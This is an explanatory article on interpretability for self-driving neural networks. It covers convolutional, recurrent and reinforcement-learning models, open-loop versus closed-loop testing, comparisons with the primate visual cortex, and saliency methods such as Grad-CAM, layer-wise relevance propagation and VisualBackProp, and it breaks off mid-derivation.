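# Explaining Neural Networks That Drive: Convolutional, Recurrent and Reinforcement-Learning Models, and Visual Attention Methods

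## How neural networks drive a car, and what explaining one means

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Researchers have used such networks to steer vehicles from camera images since ALVINN, a system that Dean Pomerleau described in the late 1980s. Explaining a driving network means finding out why it produced a particular output, such as why the car steered left, braked, or drove straight past a junction where it should have turned.

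In the simplest case, a neural network turns one camera frame into one steering command. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built a network that takes frames from a camera behind the windscreen, each shrunk to 80 by 160 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each frame gives the network 38,400 numbers. The network outputs one number, the inverse of the turning radius, which a standard formula converts into a steering-wheel angle using the car's speed and geometry. The network was trained by imitation learning, which adjusted its weights until the output came close to what human drivers had done in recorded video. Nobody wrote the rule that connects the frame to the output, and none of the values inside the network carries a label such as "lane marking" or "pedestrian".

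### Modular pipelines and end-to-end models

The traditional way to build a self-driving car is a modular pipeline, a series of separate programs that each pass their results to the next. Perception detects lanes, vehicles and people. Prediction estimates where the vehicles and people will go, planning picks a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake. Surveys divide the pipeline differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) lists perception, localisation (working out where the car is), planning and control. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (Grigorescu, Cocias and colleagues, 2019) splits planning into choosing a route through the road network and finding a short-range path around other traffic.

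People can read the data that passes between modules, wherever the boundaries between them fall. If a modular car fails to slow for a cyclist, an engineer can check the logged list of detected objects. If the cyclist is missing, perception failed. If the cyclist is listed but the predicted path leads away from the road, prediction failed. If both are right, the engineer checks the planner next. This narrows the search but doesn't finish it, because the perception stage is often a neural network too, and the log shows that it missed the cyclist but not why.

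An end-to-end driving model replaces the line of programs with one trained network that maps sensor input directly to steering or to a planned path. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that when the programs are separate, engineers may tune a detector for detection scores that have little to do with planning, and earlier stages may discard information the planner needs. Training the whole network on the final driving task avoids both problems. The drawback is that, in the simplest version, an engineer can read the input image and the output command, but there are only unlabelled numbers between them.

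Most current systems sit somewhere between these extremes. Guan and colleagues describe many models called "end-to-end" that still produce readable intermediate results, such as a map of the scene from above, a grid of occupied space or a set of candidate paths. An engineer can check these results on the road only if the model still produces them there, and not just during training to help the network learn. As the model's output, a planned path allows much more checking than a steering angle alone, because it can be compared with the edge of the road and the positions of other cars before the car follows it.

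A readable intermediate result still reveals little about how the network reached its decision. The network may output a perfect map of the junction but compute the car's path mostly from its current speed. Guan and colleagues warn that when a jointly trained model drives well, it may be unclear which component is responsible, and that when it fails, it can be harder to debug than a modular system.

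### Convolution, memory and reward

Grigorescu and colleagues organised their account of driving technology around convolutional networks, recurrent networks and deep reinforcement learning, which they considered the most common deep-learning methods in the field. A single driving model can combine all three, because the first two are network architectures and the third is a way of training a network.

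A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. A filter is a little grid of weights, say five by five. The network lays it over one patch of pixels, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and a constant, and writes down the result. Then it moves the filter along and repeats the sum until it has covered the image. In symbols,

M′ = φ(M ∗ w + b),

where M is the image, w the filter, b the constant, ∗ the sliding operation and φ a simple function that usually replaces negative results with zero. M′ is a feature map: a grid of the filter's responses across the image. Training sets the weights, so one filter may come to respond to slanting bright edges wherever they appear. Further layers apply new filters to these maps and can respond to more complicated patterns.

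Values in a convolutional layer keep their position in the frame, which makes the network easier to explain. The last convolutional layer in Kim and Canny's network has 64 feature maps, each a grid of 10 by 20 cells, and a cell in the upper right of the grid corresponds to the upper right of the frame.

A recurrent network adds memory. A single frame cannot show whether the car ahead is pulling away or braking, so the network carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each video frame to the next:

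hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁).

Here xₜ is the current frame, or features computed from it, hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state from the previous frame, and f is a function whose weights stay the same at every step. The steering command depends on hₜ, so it can depend on something that left the camera's view several seconds ago. Examining only the current frame will not reveal that dependence.

In reinforcement learning the central term is the policy, the rule that maps what the car observes to an action. A network trained by imitation is a policy too, but reinforcement learning gives it no human driver to copy. The designer writes a reward instead, a number that follows each action, for example a small positive one for progress along the route and a large negative one for a collision. Training changes the weights so as to increase the total reward over time, usually in the discounted form

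R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a collision worth −100 that lies ten steps ahead counts as about −35 now. Deep reinforcement learning is the version in which a deep network does the estimating or the choosing. The car has to learn partly by crashing, so training mostly takes place in simulators, and Grigorescu and colleagues note that a policy trained only there tends to learn a biased version of the road.

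Many driving models of 2026 use transformers, networks that learn how strongly each piece of the input should influence every other piece, and they usually output a path instead of a steering angle. *Lao Siji* (2026), a paper on adapting the open-source driving software openpilot, compares it with several kinds of current planners, including DrivoR, which scores candidate trajectories, and AutoVLA, which combines vision, language and action in one model.

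### What counts as an explanation

Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, define an explanation broadly, as intelligible information that gives a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome. They sort the people who want explanations into three groups: passengers and pedestrians, developers, and regulators and insurers. In one of their cases, posed by the International Telecommunication Union, an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl named Molly as she crosses the road alone, with no witnesses. Investigators would have to reconstruct from the vehicle what it had detected and which rules and signs it had acted on.

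A definition that broad covers answers to different questions. When a car slows before a pedestrian crossing, one can ask which part of the image influenced the network. The usual answer is a saliency map, an overlay that scores each pixel or region by its estimated influence on the output. One can also ask which inner feature carried the influence. A saliency map can't answer this, because a bright patch over a person on the crossing could come from a network that responds to people or from one that responds to white stripes. For a recurrent network, one can ask which past frame mattered. For a policy trained on reward, one can ask which future reward made slowing the better choice, such as avoiding a collision or perhaps just avoiding a later penalty for harsh braking.

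An explanation can be convincing but wrong, whatever question it addresses. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. The paper is about language-processing software, but the distinction applies equally to driving models. A map that shows a network steering by a smear on the windscreen would look absurd, but if it were faithful, it would be just what an engineer needed. Conversely, a driving model may state its reasons in fluent sentences that played no part in the steering.

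Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human approval cannot test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted words over the highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though neither shows how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation method will ever be perfectly faithful, and propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

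An intervention tests whether a network needs part of an image by changing that part and holding the rest fixed. Suppose a saliency map highlights a tree beside a stop sign in many frames in which the car brakes. This shows a correlation between the highlight and the braking. To test whether the tree matters, one can cover it in a frame and run the network again. If the braking command stays the same, the network did not need the tree. If the command disappears when the sign is covered instead, the network needed the sign. Looking at more saliency maps cannot provide this kind of evidence. However, the test with the tree covered shows only that the tree made no difference in this frame while the sign was in view.

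The example is close to a real one. Kim and Canny observed that their network attended to trees and bushes in places where road signs commonly occur, so they added causal filtering, which masks each highlighted region and discards those whose removal does not matter to the network's output. The procedure also has a basis in philosophy. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on the philosopher James Woodward's view that a causal explanation consists of claims about what would happen if the thing explained were altered. On that view, highlighting a tree implies a prediction, which may be wrong, that covering the tree would change the output.

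### Testing on recordings and testing on the road

Before asking why a network steers as it does, one needs some measure of how well it steers. The common one is mean absolute steering error:

MAE = (1/N) · Σ |aᵢ − âᵢ|,

where aᵢ is the human driver's steering angle in frame i, âᵢ is the network's, and N is the number of frames. If the driver held 0, 2 and 10 degrees in three frames and the network gave 1, 2 and 5, the errors are 1, 0 and 5 and the mean is 2 degrees. Kim and Canny's best result on unseen video from one public dataset was 2.44 degrees, with a standard deviation of 3.20, so many small errors were sharing the average with some much larger ones.

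The average also doesn't reflect the direction or order of the errors. Two networks that always err by one degree have the same mean absolute error, but one that alternates between left and right wobbles along its lane, while one that always errs to the left ends up off the road.

This weakness comes from testing on recordings, which researchers call open-loop testing. The network produces an output for each recorded frame, but the next frame is always what the human driver saw next. In closed-loop testing, the network's output moves the car, and the car's new position determines the next image. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), open-loop testing cannot measure how errors accumulate, how the car interacts with other road users, or whether it recovers from a mistake. Closed-loop testing measures all three, but safety concerns largely confine it to simulation,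 as *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes.

A network's steering error can be a poor guide to how well it drives. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks and let them drive in a simulated city. Among the better half, the correlation between average squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For absolute error it was 0.61. Two of the networks had the same squared error in a town they had not trained in, yet one completed 4% of its trips there and the other 56%. Adding recordings from cameras angled to the left and right raised the correlation for squared error to 0.77, which suggests that much of the missing information was about views away from the driver's own path.

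Later open-loop tests have improved on plain error. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, checks a four-second plan for collisions, for leaving the drivable area and for progress along the route. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores and found that distance from the human path did not predict closed-loop driving across seven methods, whereas the NAVSIM score ranked eight methods in nearly the same order as a closed-loop benchmark did (a rank correlation of 0.90). Eight methods is a small sample, and a test that ranks models correctly can still overstate how well all of them drive.

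That seems to be the case with turns. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 269 turns in simulators built from real driving recordings. The four models with NAVSIM scores successfully planned 86–95% of turns there under a strict rule. When all six had to drive, they passed 36% on average, even though the rule was more lenient. The choice of simulator also mattered. One model passed 68% of the turns in one simulator and 9% in another.

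The same study uses both correlation and intervention on the car itself. Gao and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts at the same turn by the same model. In 82% of pairs, the car in the failed attempt was pointing further off the human driver's line five metres into the junction. That error could have been a symptom of failure rather than a cause, so they rotated the car by four degrees at the entry to turns that three models otherwise passed. The models then failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44. Shifting the car sideways by five centimetres, as a control, caused one failure in 176 runs. Correcting the heading of the planned path rescued about half of the failed turns they tried, while corrections of the same size in a random direction rescued almost none. A small heading error is therefore a cause of failed turns. The experiments changed only the car and the plan, not the networks'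 internals, so they do not explain why the networks fail to correct the error.

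## Convolutional networks compared with the visual cortex

The design of convolutional networks comes partly from models of the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that processes what the eyes see. Introductions to driving networks often explain convolutional networks by this comparison. Grigorescu and colleagues, for example, call them "very approximate analogies" to parts of the mammalian visual cortex. How approximate the analogy is matters for explaining a driving network, because if its layers worked like areas of the cortex, engineers could use what neuroscientists know about those areas to decide what to look for in the layers.

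### From edge-sensitive cells to trained filters

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple cells, fired when a bar or edge at a particular angle appeared at a particular place in the animal's view. Others, which they called complex cells, also responded to a particular angle but tolerated small shifts in position. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell combines the signals of several simple cells.

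Kunihiko Fukushima turned this idea into a layered computer model in 1980. According to *Deep Learning*, a review of machine vision (Serre, 2019), the model already had the sliding filters of modern networks and the function φ that replaces negative results with zero. Fukushima used this function because a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate.

In 1999 Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio added max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in a small neighbourhood. If an edge moves by a pixel, the strongest response nearby usually stays the same, so pooling reproduces the complex cells' tolerance of small shifts. *Neural Tuning Size in a Model of Primate Visual Processing*, a study of face perception, describes the stages of their model, HMAX. Units in the first stage respond to an edge at one place and size, and units in the second tolerate some change in both. Units in the third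 respond to a more complicated pattern, such as part of a face, in roughly one place, and units in the last respond to that pattern anywhere.

Yann LeCun's networks, whose best-known version dates from 1998, stacked layers similar to those in the models of the cortex but learned their filters differently. The models of the cortex learned filters for patterns that occur often in images, whether or not those patterns helped with recognition. LeCun used backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Serre notes that researchers have long considered backpropagation an implausible account of how brains learn, although some have proposed more plausible approximations. In a driving network, backpropagation shapes each filter to reduce the steering error, so a filter may come to respond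 to anything that predicts what the human driver did, including things no driver would look at.

Signals travel from the retina through the thalamus to V1, the first area of the visual cortex. In the standard account, two pathways continue from V1. The ventral pathway identifies objects, and the dorsal pathway locates them relative to one another. Convolutional networks are compared with the ventral pathway, which runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Cells in V1 respond to edges, cells in V4 respond to shapes of intermediate complexity, and activity in IT identifies an object despite changes in its position, size and pose. Similarly, the early layers of a convolutional network are supposed to respond to edges, the middle layers to parts and the late layers to whole objects.

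The ventral pathway is a slightly odd model for steering. A driver needs to know where the kerb is at least as much as what it is, and the dorsal pathway locates objects.

### Predicting neurons from a network's values

To measure the likeness, researchers show the same images to an animal and to a network, then try to predict the animal's neural responses from the network's inner values. For recording site k and image x, the prediction is a weighted sum:

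r̂ₖ(x) = cₖ + Σⱼ wₖⱼ fⱼ(x).

Here fⱼ(x) are the values in one layer of the network, and a regression fits the weights wₖⱼ and the constant cₖ on some of the images. The researchers then test the prediction on images that the regression did not use. They square the correlation between predicted and actual responses and divide it by the share of the site's variation that repeats when the animal sees the same image again. The remaining variation is noise, which no model could predict. If the correlation is 0.6, its square is 0.36, and if 72% of the site's variation is repeatable, the network explains 0.36/0.72, or half, of the repeatable variation.

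Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) used this method in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, the study that made the comparison quantitative. Two macaques viewed 5,760 images of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. The objects varied in position, size and pose, and each appeared against an unrelated background that gave no clue to its identity. Electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4.

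Yamins and colleagues then generated thousands of small convolutional networks and found that those that recognised the objects better also tended to predict IT better. The correlation between the two scores was 0.55 among about 2,000 networks with random settings. It was 0.78 among another 2,000 or so whose settings came from a search for better recognition, even though that search used no neural data.

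Yamins and colleagues followed this lead by building a larger, four-layer network, choosing its design for object recognition on a separate set of images. The top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models. The third layer matched V4 best, explaining 51.7%, against 34.1% for the best rival. As a control, they calculated how well the object's category alone could predict the neural responses. It predicted IT less well than the network did, and V4 hardly at all, so the network's similarity to the cortex went beyond the ability to categorize objects.

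However, the regression can combine hundreds of network values with whatever weights best match a neuron's responses. A high score therefore means that the layer contains, in a simple form, the information needed to predict the neuron, even if no single unit in the network behaves like it.

### Does the order of the layers match?

The V4 result suggested that a network's layers correspond to the areas of the ventral pathway, and later work extended the match. *STSBench*, which introduces a dataset of recordings from the dorsal pathway, summarises the usual finding that early layers predict V1 and later layers predict V4 and IT.

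The match between a network's layers and the visual cortex depends on what the network has learned to do. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks of the same design trained on different visual tasks. In most of them, the layer that best predicted V4 came later than the one that best predicted V1. The same layer was best for both areas in an untrained network and in networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaws made of image pieces, or locate vanishing points, where parallel lines such as the sides of a road seem to meet. Finding a vanishing point is closer to steering than recognising objects is, so an engineer can't assume that the layers of a network trained only on steering match V1 and V4 in the same order as those of a network trained to recognise objects.

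A network also does not need that order to predict the cortex. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on human brain activity in V1 to V4 instead of on a visual task. They measured the activity with fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. The resulting networks did not build up their representations in the cortical order.

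### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Many of these comparisons now use Brain-Score, an online leaderboard that tests networks on dozens of neural and behavioural experiments. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that the best networks on the leaderboard explain about half of the variance in IT, using the same recordings as Yamins and colleagues. The scoring differs in some details, but the result is close to the 48.5% reported in 2014, even though machine vision has improved greatly in the decade since.

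Recent convolutional networks are no longer the only models with top scores. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that the top model on the neural leaderboard is a vision transformer, which takes patches of an image as input. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports that a version of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, ranks third of 450 models on one set of V2 recordings. This version was trained partly on images altered to fool it.

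*Traversing the solution space* adjusted the weights of trained networks so that their internal activations changed while the scores they gave to each object category stayed fixed. This could raise or lower a network's Brain-Score by as much as switching to a different architecture would. A network's outputs, architecture and training data therefore do not determine how closely it resembles the brain.

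Some of the similarity between convolutional networks and V1 may not come from learning. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) measured similarity without regression, by comparing which pairs of images produce similar responses in the brain and in the network. An untrained convolutional network with 10% test accuracy matched human V1 better than a trained one with 75% accuracy. Sliding filters and pooling may give a network some of the structure of early vision before any training. However, the untrained network's correlation with V1 was only 0.053, so neither network matched it well.

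### Texture and feedback

Robert Geirhos and colleagues raised a different objection, about which features networks rely on. They made images in which shape and texture pointed to different objects, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly classified these images by shape, whereas convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly classified them by texture. The researchers concluded that such networks are biased towards texture. If that were true in general, a network could predict much of IT's activity while recognising objects differently from people.

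*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes this. Forcing a choice between two conflicting cues shows which one a network prefers, but not how much it depends on each, so the study weakened one kind of cue at a time. It found that the networks had no inherent texture bias but relied strongly on local shape, meaning the outlines of small parts. Modern training methods considerably reduced this reliance. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images did depend heavily on texture. According to the paper, the method never removes a cue completely, so some texture remained in the images meant to lack it.

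The reply is convincing on its main point, that reliance on texture is not built into convolution. This also means that results from photographs don't carry over to driving. A steering network may rely on the shape of a lane marking or the grain of the asphalt, depending on its training, and finding out which requires testing that network.

The networks in the previous comparisons also differ from the cortex in their wiring, because their signals mostly travel in one direction, from the image to the output. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) point out in *Going in circles is the way forward* that most connections between areas of the cortex run both ways, and that cells within an area also connect in loops. The loops matter to perception, because disturbing a visual area as signals return to it can disrupt what a person sees.

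One reply is that a loop can be unrolled. If a network with loops runs for three steps, a one-way network with three copies of its layers in sequence can do the same computation. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte accept this, and note that residual networks, a popular type of very deep convolutional network, resemble unrolled loops. Residual networks performed about as well when other researchers forced their layers to share weights, which makes them formally equivalent to recurrent networks.

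Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte still think the difference is important. A network with loops can spend more steps on a difficult image and fewer on an easy one, while a one-way network always performs the same number. Unrolling the loops also requires many more connections, perhaps more than would fit in a skull. So a one-way network might compute the same result as the cortex by a method the cortex could not use.

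### More accurate networks, less like the brain

Yamins and colleagues had found that networks that recognized objects better also matched the inferior temporal (IT) cortex more closely, but that relationship later stopped holding. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) compared 135 networks with recordings from two monkeys. Each monkey saw only 14 images, but at many different positions, so the researchers could map which parts of each image made the neurons respond.

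The networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to predict the neurons less well. In the maps, the neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that tend to accompany faces, whereas the best-fitting units in the most accurate networks responded strongly to backgrounds, which may explain the poorer predictions. The neurons are a narrow sample of the cortex, since all 95 or so came from regions that the experimenters had chosen for their response to faces. However, the 2025 paper found a similar pattern in the broader Brain-Score data, where the match with IT improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet and then declined.

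*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) reports a plateau instead of a decline. Across more than 600 networks trained under controlled conditions, the match with the brain levelled off as networks and datasets grew, while the match with human behaviour kept improving. Some of the decline in the other studies may therefore come from comparing published networks that differ in many ways at once. In both sets of results, making a network more accurate no longer makes it noticeably more like the cortex.

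In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues also tested a remedy for the decline. They trained six networks with an extra penalty whenever the regions that influenced the network differed from those that people had marked as important for recognising the object. The networks kept their usual architectures, but on average they predicted the neurons significantly better than the best of the others. This suggests that the decline came more from training than from architecture. A driving network trained to copy steering gets no such guidance about where people look.

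### Brain counterparts of memory and reward

The transformer at the top of the leaderboard and the recurrence of the cortex itself both suggest that convolutional networks are not the only kind with a counterpart in the brain. In the 2025 analysis by Linsley and colleagues, the network at the turning point, where the best scores stopped rising, combines convolution with recurrence. Its loops process a single image, though, and a good score on still photographs reveals little about whether the brain remembers a road the way a recurrent driving network does.

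Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020) observed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* that neuroscientists had so far mostly studied networks trained on labelled examples rather than by reward. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes*, Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021) compared people with a network trained by reinforcement learning. Six people played three Atari video games in an fMRI scanner, each game for an hour and a half. One was Enduro, in which the player drives as fast as possible while avoiding other cars.

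The network was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates from the screen how much future reward each possible action will bring. It had learned the games without human data. Cross and colleagues gave it the frames from the human players' games and used regression to predict each voxel's activity from the values in its four hidden layers. As one would expect for a driving game, the predictions were better along the dorsal pathway and into the posterior parietal cortex, which connects perception to movement, than along the ventral pathway.

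Cross and colleagues tested simpler explanations by trying to predict the scans from the players' button presses, the pixels, a network trained only to compress the images, and a DQN trained on one of the other games. The DQN trained on the game being played did better than all of these, except in one participant. The comparison with the other DQN is the most informative because both networks have the same convolutional design and learned from reward, so the advantage must come from having learned that particular game.

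The study does not show that reinforcement learning has a brain counterpart separate from convolution, since the DQN's first three hidden layers are convolutional. The closest evidence is that the DQN's outputs, which estimate the value of each action, tracked activity in areas that prepare and control movement. In Enduro, they did so for all six players. In a related study, *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022) trained mice and reinforcement-learning agents on the same task and found that the agents' representations of value and policy came to resemble the mice's neural activity.

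Cross and colleagues also used Enduro to examine individual filters. One that predicted brain activity well in every player responded to cars and the sides of the road. Another, which predicted it poorly in five of the six, responded to the score at the bottom of the screen. The time of day and the weather change during the game without affecting how the player should steer. Filters unaffected by these changes were better at predicting parietal activity, which suggests that this part of the brain is unaffected by them too. The similarity does not extend to how the skill is learned. In Caltech's *What Neural Networks Playing Video Games Teach Us About Our Own Brains*, Cross says the DQN needs days of nonstop play to learn games that people pick up in minutes.

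In Enduro, however, Cross and colleagues found no clear tendency for early layers to match early visual areas and later layers to match later ones. They suggest that a network with more layers might show this tendency.

### What the analogy offers for explaining steering

The analogy gives an engineer two reasonable expectations about a convolutional driving network. The first is that its values keep their position in the image, as signals do in early visual cortex. Saliency methods rely on this to connect a layer's values to places in the frame. The second is that the patterns the network responds to probably become more complicated from layer to layer, so a filter for vehicles is more likely to appear in a late layer than an early one. This second expectation is weaker, given the networks trained on vanishing points and the results from Enduro.

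Neither expectation explains a steering command. The regressions test whether a layer's values can predict a neuron's activity, not whether those values affect the network's output. For example, the DQN's filter for the score display matched the players' brains poorly, which suggests that people ignored the score while driving but doesn't show whether the DQN did. Only an intervention, such as blanking out the score or switching off the filter, could determine that.

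## Tracing a convolutional network's steering back to the image

Each cell in a convolutional layer's feature map depends only on one patch of pixels in the camera frame, and the cells keep the frame's spatial layout. An engineer can therefore trace a steering command back to regions of the image.

These patches grow with depth because each filter combines several neighbouring cells from the layer before. In PilotNet, a steering network built by the chipmaker NVIDIA, a cell in the first convolutional layer depends on a square five pixels wide. Over the next four layers the square widens to 13, 29, 45 and 61 pixels. Deep layers therefore locate things only roughly. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (Shahroudnejad, 2021) describes experiments that rebuild an image from a network's inner values. Deep layers also lose exact colours and textures,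 though they preserve the general arrangement of the scene.

In PilotNet and similar networks, the convolutional layers are followed by fully connected layers, where each value is a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer and so has no position in the frame. For this reason, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, expect the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise between recognising what is in an image and locating it. But the network produces the steering command after the fully connected layers, so a method for explaining the command needs a way to trace it back through them. The methods below differ most in how they do this, and one of them skips this step.

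### Gradients

The simplest saliency map is the input gradient,

G = ∂s/∂x,

where x is the frame and s is the steering output. For each pixel, G measures how fast s changes when the pixel's value changes very slightly. Backpropagation, which training uses to find the effect of each weight on the error, can find the effect of each pixel on the output in the same way. The calculation passes through the fully connected layers like any others.

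A pixel's influence, as measured by the gradient, differs from its contribution to the output. Suppose a network with two pixels computes s = 0.5x₁ + 0.01x₂, where x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 200. The gradient is 0.5 for the first pixel and 0.01 for the second, but the whole output of 2 comes from the second. Multiplying each gradient by its pixel value gives the correct contributions, 0 and 2. However, this method always gives a black pixel a score of zero, even if it belongs to the tyre of the car ahead.

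Gradients can also shrink to almost nothing where the output has levelled off, although the feature in question still matters. Integrated gradients address this by averaging over a series of images that runs from a baseline x̄, usually all black, to the real frame:

IG = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.

SmoothGrad reduces the speckle in gradient maps by averaging the maps of many noisy copies of the frame. Guided Backpropagation instead changes how the gradient is calculated. Whenever it passes back through a ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, it also replaces negative gradients with zero. The method became popular because its maps are much cleaner, with crisp outlines.

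All of these methods can explain only a single number, such as a steering angle. If a planner outputs a path instead, an engineer has to choose a number from it, such as the car's sideways position two seconds ahead, and a different choice can give a different map.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM carries the gradient back only as far as a convolutional layer, normally the last. It first gives each feature map a weight, which is the average gradient over that map's cells:

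αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂s/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

Here Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of map k at row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. It then adds the maps together using these weights and drops the negative results:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ).

The Grad-CAM map shows where features that raise the chosen output are active. It is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the image classifiers that Selvaraju and colleagues used, but it changes with the chosen output. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covered the cat and the map for "dog" covered the dog, whereas Guided Backpropagation gave nearly the same picture for both. The Grad-CAM maps also looked much like maps made by covering one part of the image at a time and recording the drop in score, a method that takes far more computation. To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together and called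 the product Guided Grad-CAM.

Grad-CAM works for any output that has a gradient, including the outputs of networks trained by reinforcement learning. But its ReLU step suits recognition better than steering, because it hides whatever lowers the output. If positive outputs mean left, the map omits everything that pushed the car to the right, and an engineer has to run the method again on the negated output to see it.

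The averaging step can cause a more serious error. One weight per feature map makes sense in image classification, where a dog's ear is evidence for a dog wherever it appears. But a lane marking on the left of the frame may mean the car should steer right, and one on the right may mean it should steer left. If the gradients are −0.3 across the left half of a map and +0.3 across the right half, they average to zero, and Grad-CAM leaves out a feature that the steering depends on.

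### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a quantity to share out. It starts with the output value and divides it among the units of the layer before, in proportion to what each one supplied, then repeats the division down to the pixels. The basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ,

where aᵢ is the value of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from it to unit j in the next layer, and Rⱼ is the relevance that unit j has already received. If two units supplied 6 and 2 to a unit with relevance 4, they receive 3 and 1. The total stays at 4, so the final map measures how the output divides among the pixels.

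The basic rule can produce very large values when contributions nearly cancel. If the two units supplied 6 and −5.9, the divisor would be 0.1 and they would receive 240 and −236. A common variant, the z⁺ rule, avoids such numbers by counting only positive contributions, which gives smoother maps. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, note that for networks made only of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling, the basic rule gives exactly the gradient multiplied by the input. Researchers have since used relevance to trace an output to single features inside a network as well as to pixels.

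### VisualBackProp

NVIDIA's engineers wanted a map they could watch while the car was driving. In *VisualBackProp*, Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) built one from values the network already computes. They reasoned that deeper feature maps contain less irrelevant information, while shallower ones have higher resolution, so multiplying the two should keep the relevant regions and sharpen them.

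The procedure averages the feature maps in each convolutional layer to get one map per layer. It enlarges the deepest average to the size of the one before it by spreading each value over the patch that the filter covered, then multiplies the two maps cell by cell. It enlarges the product, multiplies it by the next average, and repeats this until the map is the size of the image. Finally, it rescales the values to lie between 0 and 1.

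This small example uses two convolutional layers and a strip of eight pixels in place of an image. The shallow layer has two feature maps of four cells each, and the deep layer has two maps of two cells each. Each enlargement doubles the width.

| Step | Values |
|---|---|
| Deep maps A and B | (0, 4) and (2, 2) |
| Their average | (1, 3) |
| Enlarged to four cells | (1, 1, 3, 3) |
| Shallow maps C and D | (6, 0, 0, 4) and (2, 0, 2, 4) |
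| Their average | (4, 0, 1, 4) |
| Product | (4, 0, 3, 12) |
| Enlarged to eight pixels | (4, 4, 0, 0, 3, 3, 12, 12) |
| Divided by 12 | (0.33, 0.33, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 1, 1) |

The shallow layer responds equally at both ends of the strip. The right end comes out three times brighter because the deep layer is more active there.

The table doesn't include the steering command, which the network computes in an output layer. Suppose one network's output layer multiplies the second cell of map A by 0.1 and ignores everything else. Its steering output is 0.4, entirely from the right half of the strip. Another network has the same convolutional layers, but its output layer uses only the first cell of map B, multiplied by −0.1. Its output is −0.2, entirely from the left half. VisualBackProp gives both networks the same mask, brightest on the right.

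It follows that a network with outputs for steering and braking would get one mask for both, and that the mask can't show whether a region pushed the car left or right. The theory in the paper reflects this too. Bojarski and colleagues define the contribution of a pixel X as its contribution to the last convolutional layer:

φ(X) = γ(X) Σ_P Π_e [aₑ/(aₑ + bₑ)] wₑ.

Here γ(X) is the pixel's value. The sum runs over all paths P from the pixel to that layer and the product over the connections e along a path. Each connection has a weight wₑ and leads to a neuron with activation aₑ and bias bₑ. They prove that VisualBackProp computes a simpler quantity,

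φ_VBP(X) = c · γ(X) Σ_P Π_e aₑ,

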